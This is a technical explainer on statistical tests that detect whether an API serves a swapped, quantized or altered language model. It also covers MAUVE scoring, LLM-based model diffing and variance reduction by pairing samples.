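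A rejection shows that the output distributions differ on the chosen prompts, but not that the provider swapped or compressed the model. When Gao and colleagues ran the same model at temperature 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1, the test detected the mismatch in at least 97% of trials. The formatting around the user's message can also change the responses. The standard Llama-3.1 template inserted the current date, but the providers' token counts showed that they were using the older Llama-3 template. The researchers used it for their reference too, since a mismatch could have made honest providers fail the test.

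Passing the audit also doesn't show that the distributions are equal. Allowing two versions of the reference and comparing characters both reduced the audit's power. In simulations, the complete procedure always detected a 4-bit version of Llama-3 8B, but it never detected an 8-bit version and detected a watermarked one only 12% of the time. It detected an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B 12% of the time, and 8-bit versions of the two 70B models at least 92% of the time. A pass is therefore good evidence against 4-bit quantization for all four models, but against 8-bit quantization only for the two larger ones.

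The distance also predicts differences in accuracy only loosely. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between versions of the same model with the difference in their accuracy on the coding problems. They found an R² of 0.392, which means a linear fit on the MMD explains about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps. Many of the exceptions were pairs in which both versions solved less than 10% of the problems but failed in different ways. For instance, Perplexity's Llama-3.1 8B returned incorrect code, while the 4-bit version returned nonsense. A high MMD also doesn't show which model is better, because some services that differed from the reference were more accurate than the reference.

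### Tests on linguistic features

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) compare measurable features of the text instead of whole responses. They had five older OpenAI models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, including 2,000 reviews per model. Software scored each text for properties such as sentiment, vocabulary range and the use of particular kinds of words. They then compared one model's scores with another's using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. These features were enough to distinguish between models.

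Testing many features raises the risk of a false positive. With 20 independent features and a threshold of 0.05, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to differ even if the models are identical. Dima and colleagues address this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, and Fisher's method, which combines the p-values into one. If two features each have a p-value of 0.08, neither falls below the corrected threshold of 0.025, but Fisher's combined p-value is 0.039. Fisher's method assumes that the features are independent, but features of the same text, such as two measures of its emotional tone, often are not.

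Unlike a Hamming distance, a feature test also gives some idea of what has changed, but it misses any change outside its list of features.

### One response per prompt

A dishonest provider could notice an auditor who repeats prompts, and answer those prompts with the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt only once. The prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT, so the requests look like ordinary traffic.

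For each prompt, the auditor also generates 100 responses with a local copy of the reference model, then scores these and the service's response by how surprising each is to the reference model. At each position, the model ranks the vocabulary from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the chosen tokens' ranks. The auditor then finds the percentile of the service's score among the 100 reference scores. If it is higher than 73 of them and there are no ties, the percentile is 0.73.

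If the service runs the reference model, its response is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so the percentiles over many prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it runs a model that picks less likely tokens more often, the percentiles bunch towards 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the percentiles depart from an even spread and gives a p-value. The method assumes that different models produce different distributions of scores. If two models wrote different texts with the same distribution of scores under the reference model, the test would miss the difference.

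Zhu and colleagues compared their rank test with the Hamming test, allowing each test 100 responses from the service. They varied the share of requests that went to a substitute model from none to all and averaged the power over that range. For 4-bit versions of three small models, the rank test averaged 0.39, 0.64 and 0.59, and the Hamming test averaged 0.21, 0.63 and 0.50. For 8-bit versions, neither test averaged more than 0.16. A test that could not distinguish the models at all would still average 0.05 because of false positives, so both were close to useless there. The comparison may have put the Hamming test at a disadvantage because it used 10 responses to each of only 10 prompts, and Gao and colleagues found that the test's power increases with the number of prompts.

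When Zhu and colleagues tried both tests on commercial services, the tests gave very different results for one endpoint, Mistral 7B on Hugging Face. The Hamming test rejected every time, and the rank test rejected only 19% of the time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each response, which moved every character one position to the left. After the researchers put the space back, the Hamming test rejected only 21% of the time. The Hamming test's original result was correct by Gao and colleagues' definition, because text without the space is different text. But few users would care about that difference, and the size of the distance did not show how trivial its cause was.

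The rank test requires a local copy of the model, so it can't check closed models such as Claude or GPT. Even for open models, a copy can be expensive to run. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) reports that the smallest recommended installation of Kimi K2, an open model, needs 16 high-end graphics processors to handle long inputs.

### Tracking the probabilities of the first token

If a service reports its model's token probabilities, an auditor can compare them directly instead of relying on sampled text, which is a noisy guide to them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These numbers vary a little between identical requests, partly because the service processes each request alongside others that arrive around the same time. The auditor therefore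 repeats the request several times, averages each token's log-probability, takes the mean absolute difference between the averages from two dates, and uses a permutation test to get a p-value.

To compare this method with others, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five models, some only one training step from the original. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the test statistic is higher for a changed model than for an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The yearly cost assumes hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices.

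| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| First-token log-probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Hamming test | 0.670 | $146 |

The Hamming test did worse here than its earlier power suggested, at least partly because many of the changes were much smaller than 4-bit quantization. The main drawback of log-probability tracking is that many endpoints don't return log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues checked 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and only 23% returned them. Several of the main commercial models have stopped doing so. Looking only at the first token could also miss a change that appears later in a response, such as a setting that makes answers shorter, though Chauvin and colleagues expect such changes to be rare.

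### Ties near temperature zero

Greedy decoding usually hides small differences between models, but it exposes them when the two most likely tokens are tied. Suppose two tokens have equal scores and a small update raises one score by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's share of their combined probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and detecting this would take a huge number of samples. At temperature 0.001, its share rises from 50% to 99.995%. If one token had started well ahead, it would be sampled almost every time at this low temperature, both before and after the update.

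In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this. As the temperature approaches zero, sensitivity to almost any small change in the weights grows without limit if the top tokens are tied, and falls to zero if they are not. They call prompts that produce ties "border inputs". Exact ties should be very rare in theory, but computers round the scores, and small variations between runs can decide a near-tie either way.

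B3IT finds border inputs by sending many short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that get more than one answer. It then collects 50 reference responses to each of five border inputs, and a later check needs only three new responses to each. In the basic version of the test, the auditor concludes that the model has changed if any token appears in one set of responses but not the other. This compares the supports of the two distributions, the sets of tokens that each can produce, and ignores how often each token occurs.

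With so few samples, the basic version would raise too many false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely, three responses are all the same a quarter of the time, and the missing token then looks like a change. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues therefore estimate the total variation distance for each border input, average it over the five inputs, and compare the average with a threshold. On altered versions of nine models, this test had an AUC of 0.9, and running it hourly cost $2.20 a year. The Hamming test at temperature zero had an AUC of 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

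B3IT doesn't need log-probabilities or a copy of the model, but it needs control over the temperature and access to the first token. It couldn't work with two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. It also shows little about how much responses would differ under a user's own decoding rule, since a change that flips a tie at temperature zero may shift probabilities at temperature 1 by a fraction of a percentage point. Because border inputs are specific to a model, the method is useful for comparing a service with its own past but not for measuring how far apart two different models are.

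### Asking for a random choice

Language models asked to pick a random number or colour strongly prefer some options, and these preferences vary from model to model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses them to identify models from single-token answers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bases a two-sample test on them, for use on relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models.

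The auditor asks five multiple-choice questions 50 times each, with temperature 1 and top-p 0.8 where the service allows these settings. For each question, a chi-squared test compares the answer counts with those in 1,000 stored responses from the official service. Exact matching works much better here than for prose because the few possible answers recur often. Only some questions may separate two models clearly, so Miao and colleagues combine the five p-values with a method that gives most weight to the smallest. If one question has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.005.

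They tested all 240 ordered pairs of 16 current models, including pairs from the same family, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. For the four models they studied in most detail, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time, counting both detected substitutions and correct passes. Each check cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus at most $0.96 to collect the stored responses. These results cover only complete substitution by another model. None of the 16 models was a quantized copy of another, so the success rate may not carry over to detecting quantized copies, which is harder.

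Miao and colleagues also kept the model the same and changed only its settings or instructions. After minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter length limit, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of the time after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in a particular format. A relay that adds its own instructions could therefore fail even though it serves the model it advertises. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by widening the null hypothesis to cover the many legitimate ways of serving a model.

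The table sets out what each test requires and what it is likely to miss.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Requests per check | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming MMD | Text; samples from a reference | About 250 | 16-bit and some 8-bit versions |
| Linguistic features | Text; samples from a reference | Up to 2,000 | Changes outside the chosen features |
| Rank-based uniformity | Text; a local copy of the model | 100 | Most 8-bit versions |
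| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 10 | Changes after the first token |
| B3IT | First token; control of temperature | 15 | Changes that leave the ties intact |
| Random choices | Text; samples from a reference | 250 | Changes that leave simple choices alone |

Log-probability tracking is the best choice for monitoring a service over time if the service returns log-probabilities, and B3IT is a good substitute if it doesn't. Neither method tests complete responses under the decoding rule that users choose. The Hamming test is the most direct of the six for that purpose, although it needs many more tokens.

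### Audits since 2024

Cheaper tests make it possible to monitor many services at once. Using log-probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes. All but three were in open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable because anyone can download the original. No provider confirmed a change. Two didn't reply, and two others said they couldn't share details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

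In the B3IT study, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. An entry in Together AI's public change log confirmed one of these changes. The company had begun redirecting requests for Mistral 7B to a different, 14-billion-parameter model.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited unofficial resellers using Gao and colleagues' test and methods for identifying models from their outputs. It found that they often served a different model from the one they advertised. One reseller's "GPT-5" appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and another's "GPT-4o mini" appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B.

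## How can the size and the content of a difference be measured?

The MMD gives some idea of how far apart two output distributions are, but the kernels in Gao and colleagues' audit compare exact wording. MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1, instead compares how often each side produces each broad kind of text. Neither number shows what the difference consists of, so researchers have a language model read both sets of responses and list how they differ.

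### Why KL divergence fails after truncation

KL divergence can measure size under ancestral sampling, but truncation usually makes it infinite. Suppose A gives five tokens the probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.11, 0.05 and 0.04, and B gives the same tokens 0.50, 0.41, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02. KL(P‖Q) for this step is 0.07. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 keeps three tokens for A but only two for B. A then produces the third token 12% of the time and B never does, so KL(P‖Q) becomes infinite. The total variation distance rises only from 0.11 to 0.12.

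Over the hundreds of steps in a long response, two models will nearly always have such a mismatch. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) point out in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* that a model using top-k or nucleus sampling will therefore probably have an infinite KL divergence from human text, even though these rules tend to improve the text. If the divergence is infinite for every model, it can't be used to rank them.

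The solution is to compare each distribution with a mixture of the two:

R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. A response from R comes from A with probability λ and from B otherwise, so R gives some probability to everything that either model can produce. Because R(y) is at least λP(y), the ratio P(y)/R(y) is at most 1/λ, and KL(P‖R) is at most ln(1/λ). With an equal mixture, neither KL(P‖R) nor KL(Q‖R) can exceed ln 2, or 0.69. Their average is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0.05 for the truncated step above.

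### Two kinds of error and one curve

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, used such mixtures to measure how close a model's text is to human writing. Here P is the distribution of human text and Q is the model's output distribution. KL(Q‖R) measures Type I errors, in which the model produces text that people would be very unlikely to write, such as a passage that repeats itself. KL(P‖R) measures Type II errors, in which the model fails to produce text that people do write, perhaps because the decoding rule has cut off the rarer words.

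Both numbers depend on λ, so MAUVE covers its whole range. Each value of λ gives one point on a graph, with the coordinates

(exp(−c × KL(Q‖R)), exp(−c × KL(P‖R)))

The scaling constant c is 5 by default. The exponential maps a divergence of 0 to 1 and a very large divergence to nearly 0, so the points form a curve inside the unit square. MAUVE is the area under this divergence curve. If P and Q are equal, both divergences are 0 for every λ, so MAUVE is 1.

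The earlier example of two models answering a factual question shows the arithmetic. Both were right 70% of the time, but A was wrong 10% of the time and B 30%, because only A ever said "I don't know". With A in the place of human text, three of the points are:

| λ (weight on A) | KL(Q‖R) | KL(P‖R) | Point on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.021 | 0.358 | (0.90, 0.17) |
| 0.5 | 0.122 | 0.069 | (0.54, 0.71) |
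| 0.9 | 0.275 | 0.003 | (0.25, 0.99) |

The area under the whole curve is 0.67. With c = 1, the same two distributions would score 0.97, so a MAUVE score means little unless the reader knows c. According to Pillutla and colleagues, the choice of c doesn't affect how models rank.

### From texts to clusters

The example has only three possible responses. Real models have far too many to count one by one, so MAUVE sorts the texts into groups:

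1. Sample texts from both sides. In their experiments, Pillutla and colleagues used 5,000 human texts and 5,000 model texts that continued the same openings.
2. Run each text through a language model, GPT-2 Large by default, and record its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. Similar texts tend to have similar embeddings.
3. Pool the embeddings from both sides and divide them into 500 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each embedding to the nearest of 500 centres and adjusts the centres until they settle.
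4. Count what share of each side's texts falls into each cluster. This gives two histograms.
5. Treat the histograms as P and Q, trace the divergence curve and compute the area under it.

Clustering the pooled embeddings ensures that each cluster means the same thing for both sets of text. Using anywhere from 100 to 5,000 clusters produced almost the same ranking of models as using 500.

Some clusters contain texts from only one side, perhaps just because the sample is small. Pillutla and colleagues (2023) therefore added 0.5 to every count of texts before computing the shares. This raised the scores slightly but did not change the ranking of models.

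### Agreement with human judgements

In 2021, Pillutla and colleagues compared the score with human ratings to find out whether it matches what readers notice. They used four sizes of GPT-2, each with ancestral and with nucleus sampling, and added human text as a ninth setting, which gave 36 pairs to compare. They collected 90 ratings for each pair from a pool of 214 crowd workers. The workers read two continuations of the same opening, each up to 256 tokens long, and used a five-point scale to say which was more human-like, interesting or sensible.

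Pillutla and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model to turn these ratings into a single quality score for each setting. They fitted the scores so that the difference between two settings' scores matches the log odds that people prefer one to the other. The table shows the rank correlation between these human scores and two automatic measures, where 1 means identical rankings. The perplexity gap is the difference in perplexity between the model's text and human text.

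| Measure | Human-like | Interesting | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE, 2021 | 0.952 | 0.810 | 0.857 |
| MAUVE, 2023, worst case | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.762 |
| Perplexity gap | 0.810 | 0.643 | 0.738 |

These correlations cover only eight settings. A value of 0.952 means the two rankings differed only by two swaps of neighbouring settings. For the worst-case figures, Pillutla and colleagues moved each MAUVE score up or down by one standard deviation, choosing the combination that lowered the correlation most. Under this stricter rule, the perplexity gap's correlations stayed the same, and MAUVE's were only slightly higher.

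MAUVE has a clearer advantage when text is bad in an unusual way. Pillutla and colleagues generated nonsense by choosing the first 15% of tokens at random and the rest to match the perplexity of human text. The perplexity gap was only 0.05, which would suggest excellent writing, but the MAUVE score was 0.06.

### What the score responds to

Pimentel and colleagues argue that MAUVE works for a different reason than its developers first thought. The KL divergence between two distributions of texts is the sum of the divergence between their cluster histograms and the average divergence between the texts within each cluster. MAUVE's histograms capture only the first part. If two models never write the same text as each other but spread their texts across the clusters in the same proportions, their histograms are identical and MAUVE is 1.

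Ignoring differences within clusters seems to help. Pimentel and colleagues computed five divergences, including MAUVE's area, both from clusters and from simple statistical models of word sequences. All five agreed better with human ratings when computed from clusters, and two simpler divergences did slightly better than MAUVE's. The researchers concluded that MAUVE works well because of the clusters rather than the curve.

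In 2023, Pillutla and colleagues replied that the clusters weren't essential either. They estimated the divergences without clusters, for instance from how many of each text's nearest neighbours came from each side, and at the best settings got nearly the same rankings. They think the embedding matters most. They also found that the choice of divergence made little difference. Total variation distance, computed on the same clusters, ranked the models exactly as MAUVE did. It is an attractive alternative because its value is easy to interpret, as the largest difference in how often the two sides' texts fall into any set of clusters.

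The embedding also determines which differences the score misses. Pimentel and colleagues altered 2,500 human-written articles in various ways and compared them with 2,500 unaltered ones. Deleting every "a", "an" and "the" had almost no effect on the scores. Articles without these words were closer to human writing than GPT-2 XL's text was by every cluster-based divergence. Cutting the articles to a third of their length had a larger effect, and shuffling the words had a very large one. The MAUVE difference between two sets of text can therefore be small even when any reader would notice that their grammar differs.

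### Why string kernels detect changes but rank quality poorly

Pillutla and colleagues also tried MAUVE with string kernels instead of a learned embedding to measure similarity. One kernel compared the three-token sequences in two texts, and another also counted matches with gaps between the tokens. The kernels' worst-case correlations with ratings of human-likeness were 0.500 and 0.286 respectively, compared with 0.857 for the standard embedding. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that the Hamming kernel, which also compares strings, was the best at detecting altered models.

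The two studies had different aims. A consistent shift in wording is enough to detect a change, whether or not it affects quality. If B stopped using "the", comparing short token sequences would reveal it quickly, while MAUVE's clusters would barely change. A measure that ranks models by quality has to give little weight to differences that readers ignore and a lot to those they care about, and string overlap doesn't distinguish between them.

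The data also suited string kernels better in Gao and colleagues' study than in the MAUVE study by Pillutla and colleagues. Gao and colleagues compared only responses to the same prompt, so the texts were about the same thing and often used the same words. In the MAUVE study, each model continued thousands of different openings once, and texts on different topics share few long strings. String kernels are also slow to compute, which limited Pillutla and colleagues to 800 samples for one kernel and 200 for the other, compared with their usual 5,000. With so few samples, the gaps between settings were often smaller than the random variation between runs, which may partly explain the low correlations. Those correlations also measure agreement with human ratings, not the power to detect a change.

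A string kernel is better for an auditor checking whether a provider has altered a model, while embeddings are better for measuring how different two models would seem to a reader.

### When both sides are models

MAUVE's developers built it to compare a model with human text, but the calculation can also compare two models. Pillutla and colleagues show that swapping P and Q leaves the score unchanged, so either model can take the place of human text. But when two models are compared, text that B writes and A doesn't is no longer an error, since A isn't a standard of quality. The score measures how far apart the models are, not which is better.

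Comparing each model with human text doesn't measure how much the models differ from each other. If A is too repetitive and B wanders off the subject, both might score 0.85 against human text and yet be very different. The human ratings are also weak evidence of how large a difference people would notice between two modern chat models, because they support MAUVE as a measure of closeness to human writing, and all the model text came from GPT-2.

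Even two identical models would have a MAUVE score slightly below 1 by chance, so comparing two separate sets of responses from A gives a baseline. Pillutla and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from any single score. They recommend using MAUVE for relative comparisons, such as whether a new version is closer to the old one than a competitor's model is, and warn that subtle differences are hard to measure.

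If the embedding comes from one of the models under comparison, it might be biased towards that model. Pillutla and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-2 with Grover, a model that writes news articles, using embeddings from each in turn. Both sets of embeddings placed Grover's articles closer to real news than GPT-2's articles, so neither was visibly biased towards its own model. The histograms also pool the responses to all prompts, so opposite differences on different prompts can cancel out when the responses fall in the same cluster.

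### Putting a difference into words

Users can't tell from a score of 0.67 what to expect from a new model. Model diffing is the search for differences in behaviour that nobody specified in advance. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that need only the text of the responses. Both start with 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and one response from each model to each prompt.

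One method relies on a language model throughout:

1. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads both responses, lists the ways in which they differ and notes which model shows each property more strongly.
2. Software replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" look the same. It then embeds the descriptions and clusters them.
3. Gemini summarises each cluster as a hypothesis that someone could test, such as "provides short and concise answers".
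4. Software restores the names and assigns the hypothesis to the model that most descriptions in the cluster named. If fewer than 65% named the same model, it drops the cluster.

The other method comes from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a habit of punctuation. One open model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes the responses of both A and B, and software counts how many of each model's responses activate each feature. Gemini then turns the features with the largest differences in counts into hypotheses about how A and B differ. Because the features come from Llama, the method also works when A and B are closed.

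### Checking a description on fresh samples

A hypothesis from either method fits the responses that suggested it, but that is weak evidence. Suppose A and B are identical, and a cluster contains 20 descriptions that name A or B by chance. There is a 26% chance that at least 13 of them (65%) name the same model. A hundred such clusters would therefore yield about 26 false hypotheses. On new responses, each would point to the right model only about half the time.

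Kempf and colleagues therefore tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The judge received a hypothesis, a prompt and the two responses in random order, with no indication of which model the hypothesis named. It then chose the response that better fit the hypothesis, or neither. The frequency of a hypothesis is the share of prompts for which the judge chose a response, and its accuracy is the share of chosen responses that came from the model the hypothesis named.

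Reporting frequency and accuracy separately avoids a confusion in earlier work, which combined them into a score equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A property that appears in 10% of the pairs and always points to the right model would score 0.10, the same as one that appears in every pair but points to the right model only 55% of the time.

### What the methods found

Kempf and colleagues applied both methods to three pairs of models. Each of the first two pairs was a small open model before and after fine-tuning. Qwen 2.5 7B was fine-tuned on risky financial advice, and Gemma 2 9B was fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. The third pair was the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview from September 2025. The table gives some of the hypotheses for Qwen and Gemini, with results from the new prompts.

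| Hypothesis | Method | Frequency (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives unethical or dangerous advice | Language model | 3.4 | 100 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives much shorter responses | Language model | 82.6 | 94.2 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives counter-intuitive, potentially harmful advice | Autoencoder | 17.2 | 96.5 |
| Gemini preview presents information in tables | Language model | 11.4 | 96.5 |
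| Gemini preview uses more table symbols | Autoencoder | 9.2 | 95.7 |
| Gemini preview uses clear headings and sections | Language model | 87.4 | 70.0 |

The hypothesis about dangerous advice applied to only 17 of the 500 pairs, but the judge chose the fine-tuned model in all 17. If the choices were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 131,072. Although this difference is rare, it is probably the most important one in the table.

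Direct counts confirmed some of the findings without relying on a judge. The fine-tuned Qwen's responses averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 before fine-tuning. The share of Gemini responses with a table rose from 0.7% in the stable version to 13.9% in the preview, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Kempf and colleagues describe the changes to Gemini as previously undocumented.

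Overall, the two methods were about equally accurate. The language model's hypotheses were more general, while the autoencoder's often concerned particular symbols or words. For both fine-tuned models, average accuracy exceeded 87% with either method. For the two versions of Gemini, it was only 63% for the language model's hypotheses and 72% for the autoencoder's. Guessing gives 50%, so many of the descriptions of Gemini helped only a little in telling which version had written a response.

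Neither method found that the fine-tuned Gemma assumed its user was a woman. The model made this assumption when Kempf and colleagues asked it questions such as what to wear to a wedding, but few WildChat prompts lead it to do so. They identified 57 of the 1,000 prompts as suitable for testing the assumption and sampled 200 responses to each from both versions of the model. Fewer than 7% of either version's responses assumed a female user, and the two rates did not differ significantly. If the responses to a set of prompts hardly differ in some respect, no method of describing them can reveal a difference.

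The follow-up also revealed errors by the judge. Two travel articles gave almost the same advice about modest dress, "especially for women", but the judge labeled only one as assuming a female reader. Testing hypotheses on new prompts guards against coincidence but not against a judge that consistently mislabels a property, and in this study the same model both proposed and checked many of the hypotheses. Kempf and colleagues recommend that people verify any finding with serious consequences.

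### Can a description predict behaviour?

A stricter test of a description is whether it lets someone predict what a model will do. Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) tried this in *VERBA* with pairs of simple classifiers instead of language models. The classifiers sorted rows of data into categories, for example by predicting diabetes from measurements such as glucose. The two classifiers in each pair differed in accuracy by at most 5 percentage points but disagreed on 15% to 30% of cases.

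A language model read a sample of cases with two classifiers' outputs and described how the classifiers differed. Llama 3.3 70B then received the description, a set of new cases and one classifier's outputs, and predicted the other classifier's outputs. For decision trees that disagreed on 20% to 25% of cases, the predictions were correct up to 80% of the time. Accuracy rose to 90% when the model writing the description also had information about the trees' structure.

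The figure of 80% is little or no better than copying the known classifier's outputs without reading the description, which would be correct 75% to 80% of the time. The cases on which the classifiers disagree are more informative, because copying is always wrong there. For one set of linear classifiers with the same level of disagreement, the best description led to correct predictions in 64% of these cases. But it caused mistakes where the classifiers agreed, and only 83% of the predictions there were correct. The descriptions contained some information, but not enough to be a reliable guide. Doda and colleagues did at least measure accuracy on cases that the description's author hadn't seen.

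### Descriptions from probabilities and activations

Researchers with access to token probabilities can find where in a text two models differ. Kempf and colleagues ran the preview and stable versions of Gemini over the same responses and found the tokens at which their next-token distributions differed most. They divided the KL divergence at each token by the sum of the two distributions' entropies, so that tokens on which both models were merely uncertain would not dominate. They then sampled 20 short continuations from each version at those points. In one case, every continuation from the preview version began with a heading and every one from the stable version began with bold text. Most of the differences were of this kind, so the method located differences precisely but revealed little about the models' broader behaviour.

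*BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) recorded the probabilities that two models gave each word in about 80 million words of existing text, then used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of words that one model predicted better. For instance, larger models predicted archaic spelling and dialect better, and models with chat training predicted some kinds of dialogue better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the groups and then checked the labels against examples, but the examples came from the same text that had produced the groups. The method can find differences between models with nearly the same average perplexity. However, it measures how well models predict existing text, which may not reflect what they write under a given decoding rule.

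Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals could have exposed the hidden assumption in Gemma. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explores this approach with a tool trained to put into words the activations of only one model. The paper investigates whether the tool can also describe the difference between two models' activations on the same input, which would require access to both models' weights.

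## What is gained by pairing the samples?

Even identical models give different responses when their random draws are independent, so a comparison needs many samples to tell a real difference from luck. Pairing the samples can reduce that number. Pairing by prompt, which means giving both models the same prompts, removes the effect of some prompts being harder than others. An evaluator can also couple the samples by using the same random numbers for both models' draws, which removes some of the luck in the sampling.

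### Pairing by prompt

Let X be the score of a response from A and Y the score of a response from B. The aim is to estimate the difference between their average scores. Over n independent pairs, the average of X − Y has a variance of Var(X − Y)/n, so halving Var(X − Y) halves the number of pairs needed for a given precision. Write x and y for the deviations of X and Y from their own averages. Then

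Var(X − Y) = E[(x − y)²] = E[x²] + E[y²] − 2E[xy] = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is the average product of the two deviations. It is positive if the scores tend to be high together and low together, and zero if they are independent.

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. On the easy half of the prompts, A is right 90% of the time and B 80%. On the other half, the rates are 50% and 40%. The overall success rates are therefore 0.7 and 0.6. A score with success rate s has variance s(1 − s), which is 0.21 for A and 0.24 for B. If the models answer different prompts, the covariance is zero and the variance of the difference in scores, Var(X − Y), is 0.45. If they answer the same prompts, both are right 46% of the time, compared with 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% for unrelated scores. The covariance is therefore 0.04, and the variance falls to 0.45 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.37.

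The gain is larger when prompts differ more in difficulty. Pairing by prompt requires no extra responses, and most comparisons already do it, including Gao and colleagues' test. But pairing can't remove variation in the gap between the models from prompt to prompt. In the example, A leads by 10 points on every prompt. If the lead varied, averaging out that variation would require more prompts, not more responses to the same ones.

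### Sharing the random draws

In the example, all of the remaining variance of 0.37 comes from sampling luck. Coupling reduces this variance by making the two models' outcomes move together. If A answers a single prompt correctly 70% of the time and B 60%, the variance of X − Y with independent draws is 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45. With coupling, both models use the same random number u between 0 and 1, so that A is right if u is below 0.7 and B is right if u is below 0.6. Each model keeps its own success rate, but now both are right 60% of the time, both are wrong 30% of the time, and only A is right in the remaining 10%.

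X − Y is therefore 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, so its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The formula gives the same result, since the covariance is 0.60 − 0.42 = 0.18 and 0.45 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.09. This is a fifth of 0.45, the variance without pairing, so pairing gives the same precision with a fifth of the samples.

Coupling also reduces the variance to 0.09 for the mixture of easy and hard prompts, because A leads by 10 points on both kinds. The table shows how many responses are needed from each model, one per prompt, for a standard error of 2 percentage points.

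| Design | Var(X − Y) | Responses per model |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.45 | 1,125 |
| Same prompts, independent draws | 0.37 | 925 |
| Same prompts, coupled draws | 0.09 | 225 |

How much coupling reduces the variance depends on how similar the models are. If A were right 90% of the time and B 10%, the variance would fall only from 0.18 to 0.16.

People who run simulations call this technique common random numbers. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) tested it on a simulated economy with many agents by running competing policies with the same random seed, the number that determines a computer's sequence of random draws. Reusing seeds reduced the variance when outcomes under the same seed were positively correlated, but was no better than independent runs when they were uncorrelated. By the formula above, a negative correlation would make reusing seeds worse than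 independent runs.

### The Gumbel-max method

A language model makes a draw at every token, from a vocabulary of many thousands. The Gumbel-max method couples these draws as follows:

1. For every token in the vocabulary, draw a random number u between 0 and 1. Use the same numbers for both models.
2. For each model, divide −ln(u) by the probability that the model and the decoding rule give the token.
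3. Output the token with the smallest result.
4. Add that token to the model's text, draw new random numbers and repeat.

The results in step 2 behave like waiting times that are shorter, on average, for more likely tokens. Each token's chance of having the shortest time equals its probability, so each model's output distribution stays the same. The name comes from an equivalent version, which adds Gumbel-distributed noise to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total.

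The method works with nucleus sampling as long as step 2 uses the probabilities after truncation and rescaling. An excluded token has a probability of zero, so its waiting time is infinite and it never wins. Take the earlier example in which nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 left A with three tokens and B with only two:

| Token | u | −ln(u) | Probability (A) | Result (A) | Probability (B) | Result (B) |
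|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.549 | 2.19 | 0.549 | 2.19 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.330 | 2.10 | 0.451 | 1.54 |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.121 | 1.85 | 0 | infinite |

Here A outputs the third token, while B, which can't output that token, outputs the second. If u for the third token had been 0.60, A's result for that token would have been 4.2, and both models would have output the second token.

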